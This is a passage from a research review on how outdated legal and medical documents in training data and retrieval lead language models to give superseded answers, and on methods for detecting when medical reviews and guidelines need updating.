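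The EU publishes a correction, called a corrigendum, as a separate notice and leaves the original text online. In EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could check, or 95.5%, remained. Of 100 drawn at random, 46 affected something of substance, such as a figure, a responsible authority or the scope of a rule, but only 20 did if changes of scope are excluded. For instance, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, which the correction changed to two.

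The same problem affects science. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of research papers in OLMo 2's training data, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of them, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version. When they gave one of the two, it was the uncorrected version 45% of the time, with a plausible range of 31% to 60%. A model admitted to not knowing in only one answer. These results don't prove that the datasets caused the errors. A legal model trained on data that includes EurlexResources favored the uncorrected text no more than the general model it was built from. The study is also limited because a single AI model wrote the questions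 and did nearly all the grading, and a law student checked only a handful of examples.

Gracia also tested whether the models could recognize the correct version by showing them both passages for each of the 59 corrections and asking which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, was correct 65% of the time. Gracia did not test whether adding such labels to the training data would help.

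## What models do with outdated retrieved documents

A current document can correct outdated advice stored in a model's weights. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested this a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B in March 2024. They wrote five patient cases on which the old and new guidelines disagreed. In one, a man had 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood and a raised liver enzyme. Only the new guideline recommends treating him, because it lowered the treatment threshold from 20,000 units to 2,000.

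The researchers gave GPT-4 each case twice, first on its own and then with the 2024 guideline attached as a PDF. Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with the guideline. On average, they judged that 51% of the answers written without the PDF agreed, compared with 91% of those written with it. Without the PDF, GPT-4 mostly gave the 2015 advice.

The study is small. Seven doctors judged five cases, so the rise was from 18 to 32 favorable judgements out of 35. The doctors agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-4 answered both versions of each case in the same chat, so its first answer could have affected its second. Most importantly, the researchers chose the document themselves, and nothing in the chat contradicted it. A search engine might have returned the 2015 guideline.

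Google's researchers tested both the revised and the superseded edition of a reference topic in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. The revised edition raised the Gemini models' scores, as described earlier, but with the superseded edition all seven models scored well below what they had scored with no document.

### One outdated document against a correct answer

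Ahmed and colleagues measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer, an effect they call stale-document poisoning. They collected 317 reversals, meaning questions whose official answer had changed. Of these, 87 concern medicine, 100 law, 60 software and 70 the policies of online platforms. Each reversal has a current answer and a formerly correct one, both based on official sources that carry a date.

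The researchers first ask a model each question without any document and keep only the questions it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again, this time with one outdated document in the prompt. A second model, GPT-4o, labels each new answer as current, superseded or unclear, and anything other than current counts as poisoned. The poisoning rate is:

P = (questions right without the document but wrong with it) / (questions right without the document)

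Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on its own. With outdated documents, it answers only five of those eight correctly, so P = 3/8, or 37.5%. P excludes the two questions it got wrong at the start, which separates the harm done by the documents from gaps in the model's own knowledge. As a result, each model is scored on a different set of questions, and a weak model is tested only on the changes its own knowledge already covered.

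In the mildest version of the test, the prompt contained a line beginning "Retrieved documentation from" and a year, then the old advice and the question. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer on 16 of 53 medical questions (30%), and Qwen2.5 7B on 19 of 51 (37%). Adding an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the counts to 35 (66%) and 38 (75%). For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

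Developers often write instructions like this to keep a model from answering from memory, so the higher rates may be closer to those in some products. Labeling the old document "most current" can have a similar effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, but Llama's only from 30% to 34%, which could be chance.

The next table gives poisoning rates in all four subjects when the prompt contained both the instruction and the "most current" label.

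| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall, and in medicine they did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of them (89%) wrong when given an outdated one. It was less affected in law (12 of 46), platform policy (2 of 15) and software (2 of 18), although the last two samples are tiny. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so its 89% can't be compared with the 30% and 37% from the mildest prompt.

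Replacing the outdated documents with current ones had the opposite effect. Across six open-weight models and 87 medical questions, 97% to 100% of the wrong answers became correct, and no correct answer became wrong. When prompted to follow the document, as in this test, the models mostly gave whatever answer it contained.

Whether retrieval helps on questions whose answers have changed depends on how often the search finds the current version. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly alone, 86 with current documents and about 12 with outdated ones. If each question gets one document, retrieval improves the score only when more than about 53% of the documents are current. GPT-5.5 answered 83 correctly alone but kept only nine of those answers when given outdated documents. Assuming it would answer all 87 correctly with current documents, its break-even point is about 95%.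 A stronger model needs a fresher corpus because it gains less from current documents and loses more from outdated ones. These break-even points don't apply to most of what users ask, since only a minority of their questions have answers that have changed.

### The same document at two dates

An outdated document and its replacement give different advice, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues controlled for this in a test of 50 outdated recommendations. Each model chose between the old answer and the current one, and only the date of the question changed, from within the period when the old document was valid to after it.

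With the Task Force's 2016 aspirin statement, for example, a question dated 2020 should get the 2016 advice and a question dated 2023 should not. The researchers scored each model by its applicability gap:

G = (share choosing the old answer while it was valid) − (share choosing the old answer after it expired)

A model that always follows the document scores 0, as does a model that always ignores it. A model that switches its answer to every question between the two dates scores 1. If a model chose the old answer for 45 of the 50 questions at the first date and for 39 at the second, its gap would be 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

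The researchers also tried stating in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers on only six and seven of the 50 questions when given dates alone, but on 47 to 50 when given a stated end date. The smaller models improved much less.

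The result for dates alone is understandable, because a model can't tell from a document's date when its advice expired, and some advice stays valid for decades. To switch correctly, the model would have to know from its training that the advice had changed between the two dates. If a document states an end date, the model only has to compare that date with another.

Measurements inside the two large models fit this explanation. For up to 20 questions per model, the researchers copied the model's internal activity at the question's date from the prompt where the advice was valid into the prompt where it had expired. This pushed the model strongly back towards the old answer, while the same swap at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible also contributed when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. The models seem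 to use a general ability to compare values, which can help only if the prompt contains the right date.

Recognizing that a document is old doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The researchers asked the two smaller models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 of the outdated recommendations as uncertain and only one as superseded.

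### When the model has both versions

An assistant can also retrieve the old and new versions of a guideline together. In the simplest case, the prompt makes clear which is which, and the model only has to work out what changed. Zeng and colleagues tested this with ChronoEvo, their set of 1,709 changes between successive clinical guidelines. They gave a model the earlier recommendation and supporting text from the updated guideline, each with its year, and asked for an updated recommendation.

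GPT-5 then graded each answer on whether it reflected the general direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new guideline, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose and patient group. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
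| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models recognized changes more often than they fully applied them. The difference was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and up to 37.4 points for the others. Larger versions of the same model usually scored higher on all three measures, but the difference between recognizing and applying a change hardly shrank.

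Most of the shortfall came from missing details. Qwen3 4B kept superseded advice in only 5.9% of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%, but it failed to apply the change fully in 41.5%. The prompt may have contributed because it asked for a concise recommendation, while the grading required every important component. Answers were also less likely to be complete when the recommendation was longer.

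Missing details can still matter to patients. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and judged that 144 had not fully applied the change, including 61 that they considered clinically incorrect. Their review also serves as a check on the automated grading, since GPT-5 both built the test and graded it. The surgeons found a 40.3-point gap between how often the model recognized a change and how often it fully applied it, compared with 34.0 points when GPT-5 graded the same answers. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some types of change, so these percentages don't apply to the whole set.

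Old advice persisted more when the new guideline modified a recommendation than when it added one. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation changed, 10.6% when a recommendation was widened to more patients, and 3.0% when a recommendation was added. When new guidance replaced old guidance outright, the model recognized the replacement 94.5% of the time but fully applied it 41.1% of the time.

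Zeng and colleagues also told the model explicitly to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

A model may also have to judge a single recommendation without knowing whether it is current, for example when a user pastes in an old protocol. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriftMedQA, introduced in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and infectious disease and invented an altered version of each to stand in for outdated advice. They wrote 4,290 patient scenarios around the two versions and asked seven models whether to endorse the advice in each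 scenario.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%, so both models leaned heavily towards approval. Ministral 8B had the highest rejection rate, at 80%, but its overall score implies that it endorsed no more than about 40% of the current advice. It was probably more inclined to reject advice in general, rather than better at spotting old advice.

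Wu and colleagues then gave the models a searchable store of only the 195 current recommendations and added the two best matches to each prompt. All the models they tested this way endorsed more of the current advice, but Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B became worse at rejecting the altered versions. Among pairs in which Llama 3 8B endorsed at least one version, the share in which it endorsed both rose from 45% to 70%. A likely reason is that a current recommendation resembles its altered version closely enough for a small model to read it as support for that version.

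The researchers reduced these contradictions by training three small models to prefer each current recommendation over its altered version, then combining this training with retrieval. The share of contradictory pairs fell to 26% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Ministral 8B. But the training used the same 195 pairs that the scenarios were based on, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle a guideline change they hadn't been trained on.

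DriftMedQA's altered recommendations are also a poor substitute for real outdated advice. No guideline ever contained them, so models could not have learned them from an old version or from a decade of papers citing it. DriftMedQA tests whether a model detects a wrong detail. Ahmed's reversals and ChronoEvo are better evidence about staleness because they use real changes.

### Several documents at once

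In the poisoning experiment, each document was a single line of old advice, and nothing else in the prompt disagreed with it. A real search usually returns several longer passages, some of which may be current. The poisoning rates therefore apply to searches that return only outdated text, which happens, for instance, when an index has the old version of a page but not yet its replacement. They don't estimate how often a deployed assistant gives outdated answers.

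In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the more common case in which old and current passages arrive together. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and wrote 96,124 questions about facts that had changed. They then built a search engine over the old and new versions of the articles. When it ranked results without regard to age, the top five included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%, so at least 75% of questions must have had both.

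The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of the questions. The prompt included the current date and each passage's last-modified date, with an instruction to prioritize the most recent information. The table compares two sets of three passages, each with one passage that contains the current answer. In the first set, the other two passages are on a similar subject but don't contain an answer. In the second, a passage with the outdated answer replaces one of those two. The table omits the remaining answers, which expressed uncertainty.

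| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by about 23 points, even with the correct answer beside it. The same two models lost 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers in the mildest version of Ahmed's test, which supplied only the outdated document. The tests differ too much in subject and scoring for an exact comparison, but a current passage seems to reduce the harm without removing it.

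The best order for the passages also varied by model. With the same two kinds of passage and one irrelevant one, Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.4% of questions correctly when the newest passage came first and 73.5% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest passage last, answering 63.9% correctly, compared with 41.4% when it came first. A developer who changes models might therefore need to change the order too.

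The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages. They expressed uncertainty more often when it returned neither the current nor the outdated answer.

HoH differs from real retrieval because its outdated passages come from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article and look almost identical to the current ones, while outdated material on the web is more varied. All three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, but conflicting search results can mislead newer models too, as in the wrong answer that Guan and colleagues examined.

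Documents can give competing advice even when all of them are current. Google's researchers let Gemini 3.8 Flash pick up to five topics from a catalogue of 354 in BMJ Best Practice. It picked the right topic for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of diagnostic questions, because the same symptoms fit many conditions. When the models retrieved more than three topics, they found the right one more often, but the extra competing text largely cancelled out the benefit. They also did better with a short extract from the right topic than with the whole topic, which covers many kinds of patient. In tests with several documents, some errors that look like staleness may come from competing text.

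### Ranking newer documents higher

One way to reduce the harm is to favor recent documents in the search, so that fewer outdated ones reach the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tried this by lowering the scores of older documents. The share of questions with an outdated answer in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

Ahmed and colleagues instead re-ranked the results after an ordinary similarity search. Their index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. Software took the four best matches and scored each one again:

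score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that one version supersedes another

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose an index covers 1995 to 2025 and contains both of the Task Force's aspirin statements. The 2016 statement has a recency of 0.70 and the 2022 statement has 0.90. Suppose also that the old statement matches the question slightly better, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.76. Averaging similarity and recency gives scores, before any bonus, of 0.75 for the old statement and 0.83 for the new one, so the new one ranks first. If someone had swapped the two dates when entering them, the old statement would rank first, with 0.85 against 0.73.

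The researchers tested the effect on two models' answers in law and medicine. Each table cell shows the poisoning rate with ordinary search, then with re-ranking.

| Subject and model | Correct dates | Dates missing |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

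With correct dates, re-ranking lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the previously correct answers still became wrong. Three of the four reductions were unlikely to be due to chance. Without dates, the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and one was an increase. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document in any of the four subjects, performing worse than ordinary search.

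The same group had much better results in an earlier, simpler experiment. A rule that favored the most recent document cut poisoning from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. The researchers treat this as a proof of principle because the current document always had a correct date.

The small weight given to recency may explain part of the weaker result. In the 30-year index above, being a year newer adds only about 0.017 to a document's score, so a document with a similarity advantage of 0.1 would still outrank one published two years later. Increasing the weight would fix such cases but would also lower the ranking of older documents that are still valid, as it did in the Wikipedia test.

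Ranking documents by publication date can also fail even when the dates are accurate. A web page written in 2024 that repeats the Task Force's 2016 advice on aspirin would outrank the 2022 statement that replaced it.

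## Signals that a medical review needs updating

A document's date is a poor guide to whether its advice has expired, so organizations that produce medical reviews look in newer research for signals that a review needs updating. Groups at the University of Ottawa and the RAND Corporation have each written rules for recognizing these signals. The 5.5-year median lifetime of the reviews Shojania studied is based on the Ottawa rules.

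### The Ottawa criteria

*Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) divides signals into quantitative and qualitative ones. Quantitative signals come from recalculating a review's pooled result with the new trials included. Qualitative signals come from comparing the review's conclusions with those of a newer source, which can be a practice guideline, a major textbook such as UpToDate, a pooled analysis with at least one new trial, or a "pivotal" trial. A pivotal trial is at least three times as large as the largest earlier trial or was published in one of five leading general medical journals.

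| Qualitative signal | What the newer source reports | Seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing findings | A treatment the review called effective is ineffective, or the reverse | Potentially invalidating |
| Substantial harm | The risks outweigh the benefits, so doctors should stop recommending the treatment | Potentially invalidating |
| Superior new treatment | Another treatment is so much better that most doctors would prefer it | Potentially invalidating |
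| Change in effectiveness | The benefit is more or less certain than the review found, but not the opposite | Major change |
| Expansion of treatment | The treatment also helps other patients, such as children | Major change |
| Important caveat | The benefit is limited to some patients, fades, or depends on how doctors give the treatment, or a new harm matters for some patients | Major change |
| Opposing findings from a lesser source | A smaller trial or a rival pooled analysis contradicts the review | Major change |

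A potentially invalidating signal means doctors should no longer act on the review, and its publisher would want to retract it until it is updated. A signal of major change means the review's conclusions still stand, but the new evidence could affect a doctor's decision. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* (2007) lists potentially invalidating signals for only eight of the 57 reviews in the study that had any signal.

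To judge whether findings are opposing, the researchers place each conclusion on a five-point scale: definitely effective, probably or possibly effective, uncertain, probably or possibly ineffective, and definitely ineffective. A move of two or more points counts as opposing, and a move of one point counts as a change in effectiveness. The scale is deliberately coarse, so that a change of wording from "promising" to "likely beneficial" doesn't count. But a move from "uncertain" to "definitely effective" does count as opposing, even though the old review said nothing false and is incomplete rather than superseded.

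A 1997 review of hormone therapy after menopause, for example, found no clear link with heart disease, and the researchers classed its conclusion as uncertain. A signal appeared after 1.1 years, when a pivotal trial found that the therapy gave no overall protection to women who already had heart disease. A later trial of 16,608 healthy women stopped early because the risks outweighed the benefits.

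A review can also lose its usefulness while its numbers remain correct. A 2001 review found that interferon with ribavirin worked better against hepatitis C than interferon alone. Within a year, a trial showed that a newer form of interferon with ribavirin produced a lasting response in 56% of patients, compared with 44% on the older combination. Only a qualitative signal could detect this change, because the trial compared different treatments and adding it to the old calculation would have been pointless.

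### The quantitative signals, with an example

For the quantitative signals, the researchers combine the review's pooled result with the new trials and check for two kinds of change. They consider only deaths and outcomes the review called "primary" or "main", and they ignore those labels if a review applied them to more than three outcomes.

The simpler signal is a change in statistical significance. A result is significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes the value for no effect, which is 1 for a risk ratio. The researchers ignore a change if the p-values before and after both fall between 0.04 and 0.06, because a move from 0.041 to 0.059 means very little.

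The other signal is a change of at least 50% in the size of the effect. For a risk ratio (RR) below 1, the effect is the relative risk reduction, RRR = 1 − RR, and a signal occurs if:

RRR_new / RRR_old ≤ 0.5, or RRR_new / RRR_old ≥ 1.5

If the risk ratio for death moves from 0.70 to 0.90, the reduction in risk shrinks from 30% to 10%. The new reduction is 0.33 times the old one, which counts as a signal. The researchers also tested whether the old and new results differed significantly from each other, but no review met that criterion.

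One new trial can make a review's result significant. Suppose a review pools several trials of a drug and finds a risk ratio for death of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.03. The result isn't significant because the interval includes 1. A new trial finds a risk ratio of 0.82 (0.66 to 1.02), which isn't significant either, but adding it to the review makes the pooled result significant.

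The simplest way to combine the results is to average the natural logarithms of their risk ratios, giving more weight to the more precise result. Each weight is 1/SE², where the standard error (SE) is the width of the 95% confidence interval on the logarithmic scale divided by 3.92.

| Result | Risk ratio | Logarithm | SE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.80 | −0.2231 | 0.13 | 59.2 |
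| New trial | 0.82 | −0.1985 | 0.11 | 82.6 |

The combined logarithm is the weighted average:

(59.2 × −0.2231 + 82.6 × −0.1985) / (59.2 + 82.6) = −0.209

This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.81. The combined standard error is 1/√141.8 = 0.084, which gives a confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.96. The interval now excludes 1, and the p-value has fallen from 0.086 to 0.013, so the review has a signal. The new trial made the estimate more precise but hardly changed the drug's estimated benefit, which went from a 20% reduction in deaths to 19%.

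A review of treatments for narrowed neck arteries followed the same pattern. In 2005, it reported a risk ratio for stroke or death of 1.33 (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.04) for treatment through a catheter compared with surgery. Adding three more trials changed the ratio only slightly, to 1.35 (1.02 to 1.80), but made the extra risk statistically significant.

New evidence can also make an apparent effect disappear. A 2001 review of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, found that it raised the risk of death by 68%. The largest trial in the review had 219 patients. A later trial with 6,933 patients found no difference, and the pooled risk ratio fell from 1.68 to 1.04.

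### The RAND method

RAND's method also works for the many reviews that reach conclusions without pooling any numbers. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) describes how RAND applied the method to 11 reviews for AHRQ, the US agency whose guidelines Shekelle had assessed earlier.

The researchers rerun the review's original search in only five general medical journals and the four to six specialty journals the review cited most. One reviewer selects the relevant studies and extracts their results. Meanwhile, the researchers send a list of the review's conclusions to experts, including people who worked on the original review, and ask whether each still holds.

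The researchers then grade each conclusion. It is "still valid" if they found either no new evidence or only confirming evidence, and every expert who replied agrees. It is "possibly out of date" if some new evidence might change it or a minority of the experts think so, and "probably out of date" if the new evidence is substantial or a majority think so. They reserve "out of date" for cases that even a limited search can settle, such as a drug's withdrawal from the market.

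Finally, the team gives the whole review a low, medium or high priority for updating, based on how much of it is out of date and how badly. A safety problem counts for more than a new drug in an existing class.

### A joint surveillance system

A formal comparison found that the Ottawa and RAND methods gave similar results, and AHRQ then funded a system that combined them. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes its use on 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012. The system kept RAND's limited search, expert questionnaire and four grades, and added the Ottawa criteria for judging new studies. A third group supplied safety alerts from regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada. The plan was to check each review every six months after its release until it reached high priority.

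Two of the 24 reviews were high priority for updating, five were medium and 17 were low. A review's age only roughly predicted its priority. One review reached high priority 29 months after its original search, while another was still medium priority after 62 months. The number of new studies didn't reliably predict priority either.

Experts and safety alerts contributed little. According to the team's conference abstract, *Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*, only 35% of the experts replied, and only one of nine safety alerts changed a review's priority. When the team checked ten reviews again after six months, the priority of one had changed. Ahmadzai and colleagues concluded that yearly checks would be enough.

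### Do the signals predict real changes?

A signal is useful only if a full update would change the review. Researchers seldom get to test this, because funders rarely pay to update reviews that seem current. However, AHRQ commissioned full updates of nine of the 11 reviews that RAND had assessed in 2009, including two graded low priority for updating. Shekelle and colleagues could therefore compare the earlier grades with the new conclusions.

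The nine reviews had 149 conclusions, and the researchers could match 127 of them to a conclusion in the update. They rated each match as good, fair or poor. A "still valid" conclusion was a good match if the update supported it, and a poor one if the update changed it substantially. A "possibly out of date" conclusion was a good match if the update changed it substantially, and a fair one if the update didn't change it.

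| Grade in 2009 | Conclusions matched | Good match | Fair match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All grades | 127 | 105 | 21 | 1 |

The method was best at identifying conclusions that didn't need attention. Of those graded "still valid", 98% held up, while about 78% of all matched conclusions stayed the same. The one poor match was a conclusion that drugs and surgery worked equally well for acid reflux, but the update favored surgery. One of the studies behind that change appeared after RAND's search.

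Warnings were less reliable. Only 11 of the 27 "possibly out of date" conclusions changed substantially, because the new evidence was often too weak to matter or failed the update's quality standards. The four fair matches in the "out of date" row all came from the same acid reflux review. RAND had advised deleting a conclusion because manufacturers had withdrawn the devices it covered, but one of the procedures stayed in use and another later returned.

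The priority first assigned to a whole review matched the priority it turned out to deserve in seven of nine cases. One review rated high priority deserved medium, and one rated medium deserved high. Neither of the low-priority reviews had any substantive change. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 out of a maximum of 1, but that figure is very uncertain with only nine reviews. RAND's team made both sets of judgements and knew the earlier grades when it assessed the updates.

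Purely statistical methods agree much less with one another. Pattanittum and colleagues took 80 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth whose pooled result had not been significant three years before the latest trial. They applied five methods to see which reviews the newer trials had made out of date.

| Method | What it checks | Reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa quantitative signals | Change in significance, or a 50% change in the size of the effect | 34 |
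| Recursive cumulative meta-analysis | Whether the new pooled result is at most half or at least 1.5 times the old one | 7 |
| Barrowman method | Whether the new trials have enough participants to make the old result significant | 7 |
| Sufficiency and stability | Whether the evidence is sufficient and the pooled result has stopped shifting | 0 |
| Simulated power | Whether one more trial would probably make the result significant | 0 |

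Only one review was on all three of the lists that flagged anything, and kappa for agreement among those lists was 0.14. The Ottawa list was longest mainly because of the 50% rule, which produced 31 of its 34 flags. The significance rule flagged only three reviews. All the original results were non-significant, and many non-significant effects are tiny, so a small change can trigger the 50% rule. If a risk ratio moves from 0.98 to 0.96, for example, the rule raises a signal because the benefit has doubled from 2% to 4%, though few doctors would care about the difference.

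The comparison can't show which of the five methods was right, because none of them is a reference standard. As with the Spanish guidelines, the share judged out of date depended heavily on the rule, here ranging from zero to 43%. Anyone who adopts the 50% rule should probably also require a minimum effect size.

### Finding the evidence with fewer searches

Both methods depend on finding new trials without much work. The Ottawa group tested five search strategies on its reviews. The best combination used PubMed's Related Articles feature to find papers similar to the three newest and three largest trials in the original review, along with a subject search using PubMed's Clinical Queries filter, which favors well-designed studies of treatments. It found most of the new evidence that signaled a need for updating, and left a median of 71 new records to screen per review.

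An exhaustive search for the Spanish guidelines described earlier found 69 key references (studies that could put a recommendation out of date). Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2015) later checked, in *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, how many of the 69 would turn up in two searches that took less work. One used as few search terms as possible with a narrow Clinical Queries filter. The other searched only McMaster's PLUS database.

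| Search | References to screen | Key references found | Outdated recommendations found | Hours to design and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 39,136 | 69 of 69 | 25 of 25 | 279 |
| Restrictive | 12,486 | 62 of 69 | 22 of 25 | 174 |
| PLUS | 4,486 | 18 of 69 | 10 of 25 | 28 |

The reported results slightly overstate how well the restrictive search worked, because the researchers couldn't write short searches for some questions and counted the exhaustive results for those instead. Where they did use short searches, they found 39 of 46 key references (85%) by pooling the results for a whole guideline, but only 25 when they counted just what each question's own search had found. Of the seven references missed even after pooling, four were systematic reviews and three were conference abstracts that PubMed's main database doesn't index.

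PLUS lacked 51 references, mainly because it doesn't cover the journals that published 41 of them. It had only one of 11 key references on prostate cancer because it includes few urology journals. Jeffery's comparison of medical textbooks may have undercounted out-of-date topics because it used PLUS to look for newer evidence.

The RAND and Ottawa searches may also miss key references, because they rely on a few prominent journals. The key references that PLUS missed were scattered across many journals, and only 3.4% of them appeared in the top tenth of those journals. RAND's expert questionnaire may recover some of what a limited search misses, if enough experts reply.

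### Whether the question still matters

New evidence doesn't always justify an update. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) presents a decision procedure from a panel of review authors, editors and statisticians. People considering an update first check whether the review's question still matters, whether people use the review, and whether its methods were sound. Only then do they look for new studies and methods and judge whether these would change the review's findings or credibility.

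The panel saw little reason to update a 2001 Cochrane review of rehydration salts for children with diarrhea. It considered the question settled, since the review had led the World Health Organization to recommend a new formula, which countries then adopted. It also saw little reason to update a review of amalgam fillings, because dentists now use them less. Vitamin C for colds is still a current question because the public keeps asking about it, even though 29 trials have found little or no effect.

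The procedure can also call for an update without any new trials. A Cochrane review of iron supplements in areas with malaria had found "no significant difference" between iron and placebo. An update that graded the certainty of the evidence could say with high certainty that iron doesn't cause extra cases of malaria, which is more useful to a doctor. An update may also be needed to add a large, well-known trial that wouldn't change the result, because readers may distrust a review that omits it.

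Guidelines can go out of date for reasons that a search for trials would not detect. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists changes in the value society places on an outcome, in the cost of a treatment and in the resources available for care.

### Screening new studies with language models

Language models can now do much of the screening that made frequent checks expensive. Researchers measure how well they screen with recall (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant studies the model keeps, and precision, the share of kept studies that are relevant. Most developers aim for high recall and accept low precision, because missing a pivotal trial could hide a signal entirely.

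The largest test in actual guideline work comes from Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare. In *Audited large language model triage for systematic review screening* (2026), researchers first tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 as a pair on 419 Cochrane reviews, where the models kept an average of 98.0% of the relevant studies. The agency then used the pair to screen 74,679 records for 24 new reviews. The models excluded 85.5% of the records, which cut the estimated time for first-round screening from 415 person-days to 34.

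Staff checked 600 randomly chosen exclusions and found no mistakes. In the full audit of 680 records, the models had flagged all 38 studies that the reviewers finally kept, while the consensus of the blinded human reviewers had missed seven. Finding no errors in 600 exclusions is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of about 0.5%, which could mean up to about 320 relevant studies wrongly excluded among the 63,858 excluded records.

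Other tests show how much results vary between reviews. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025), the best combinations of model and prompt had 76% to 100% recall on 119,695 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. Their precision was only 0.4% to 9.6%, so a person would need to read between 10 and 250 flagged records to find one relevant study. The same models reached up to 93% precision on a small test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant records, but in a real search almost every record is irrelevant.

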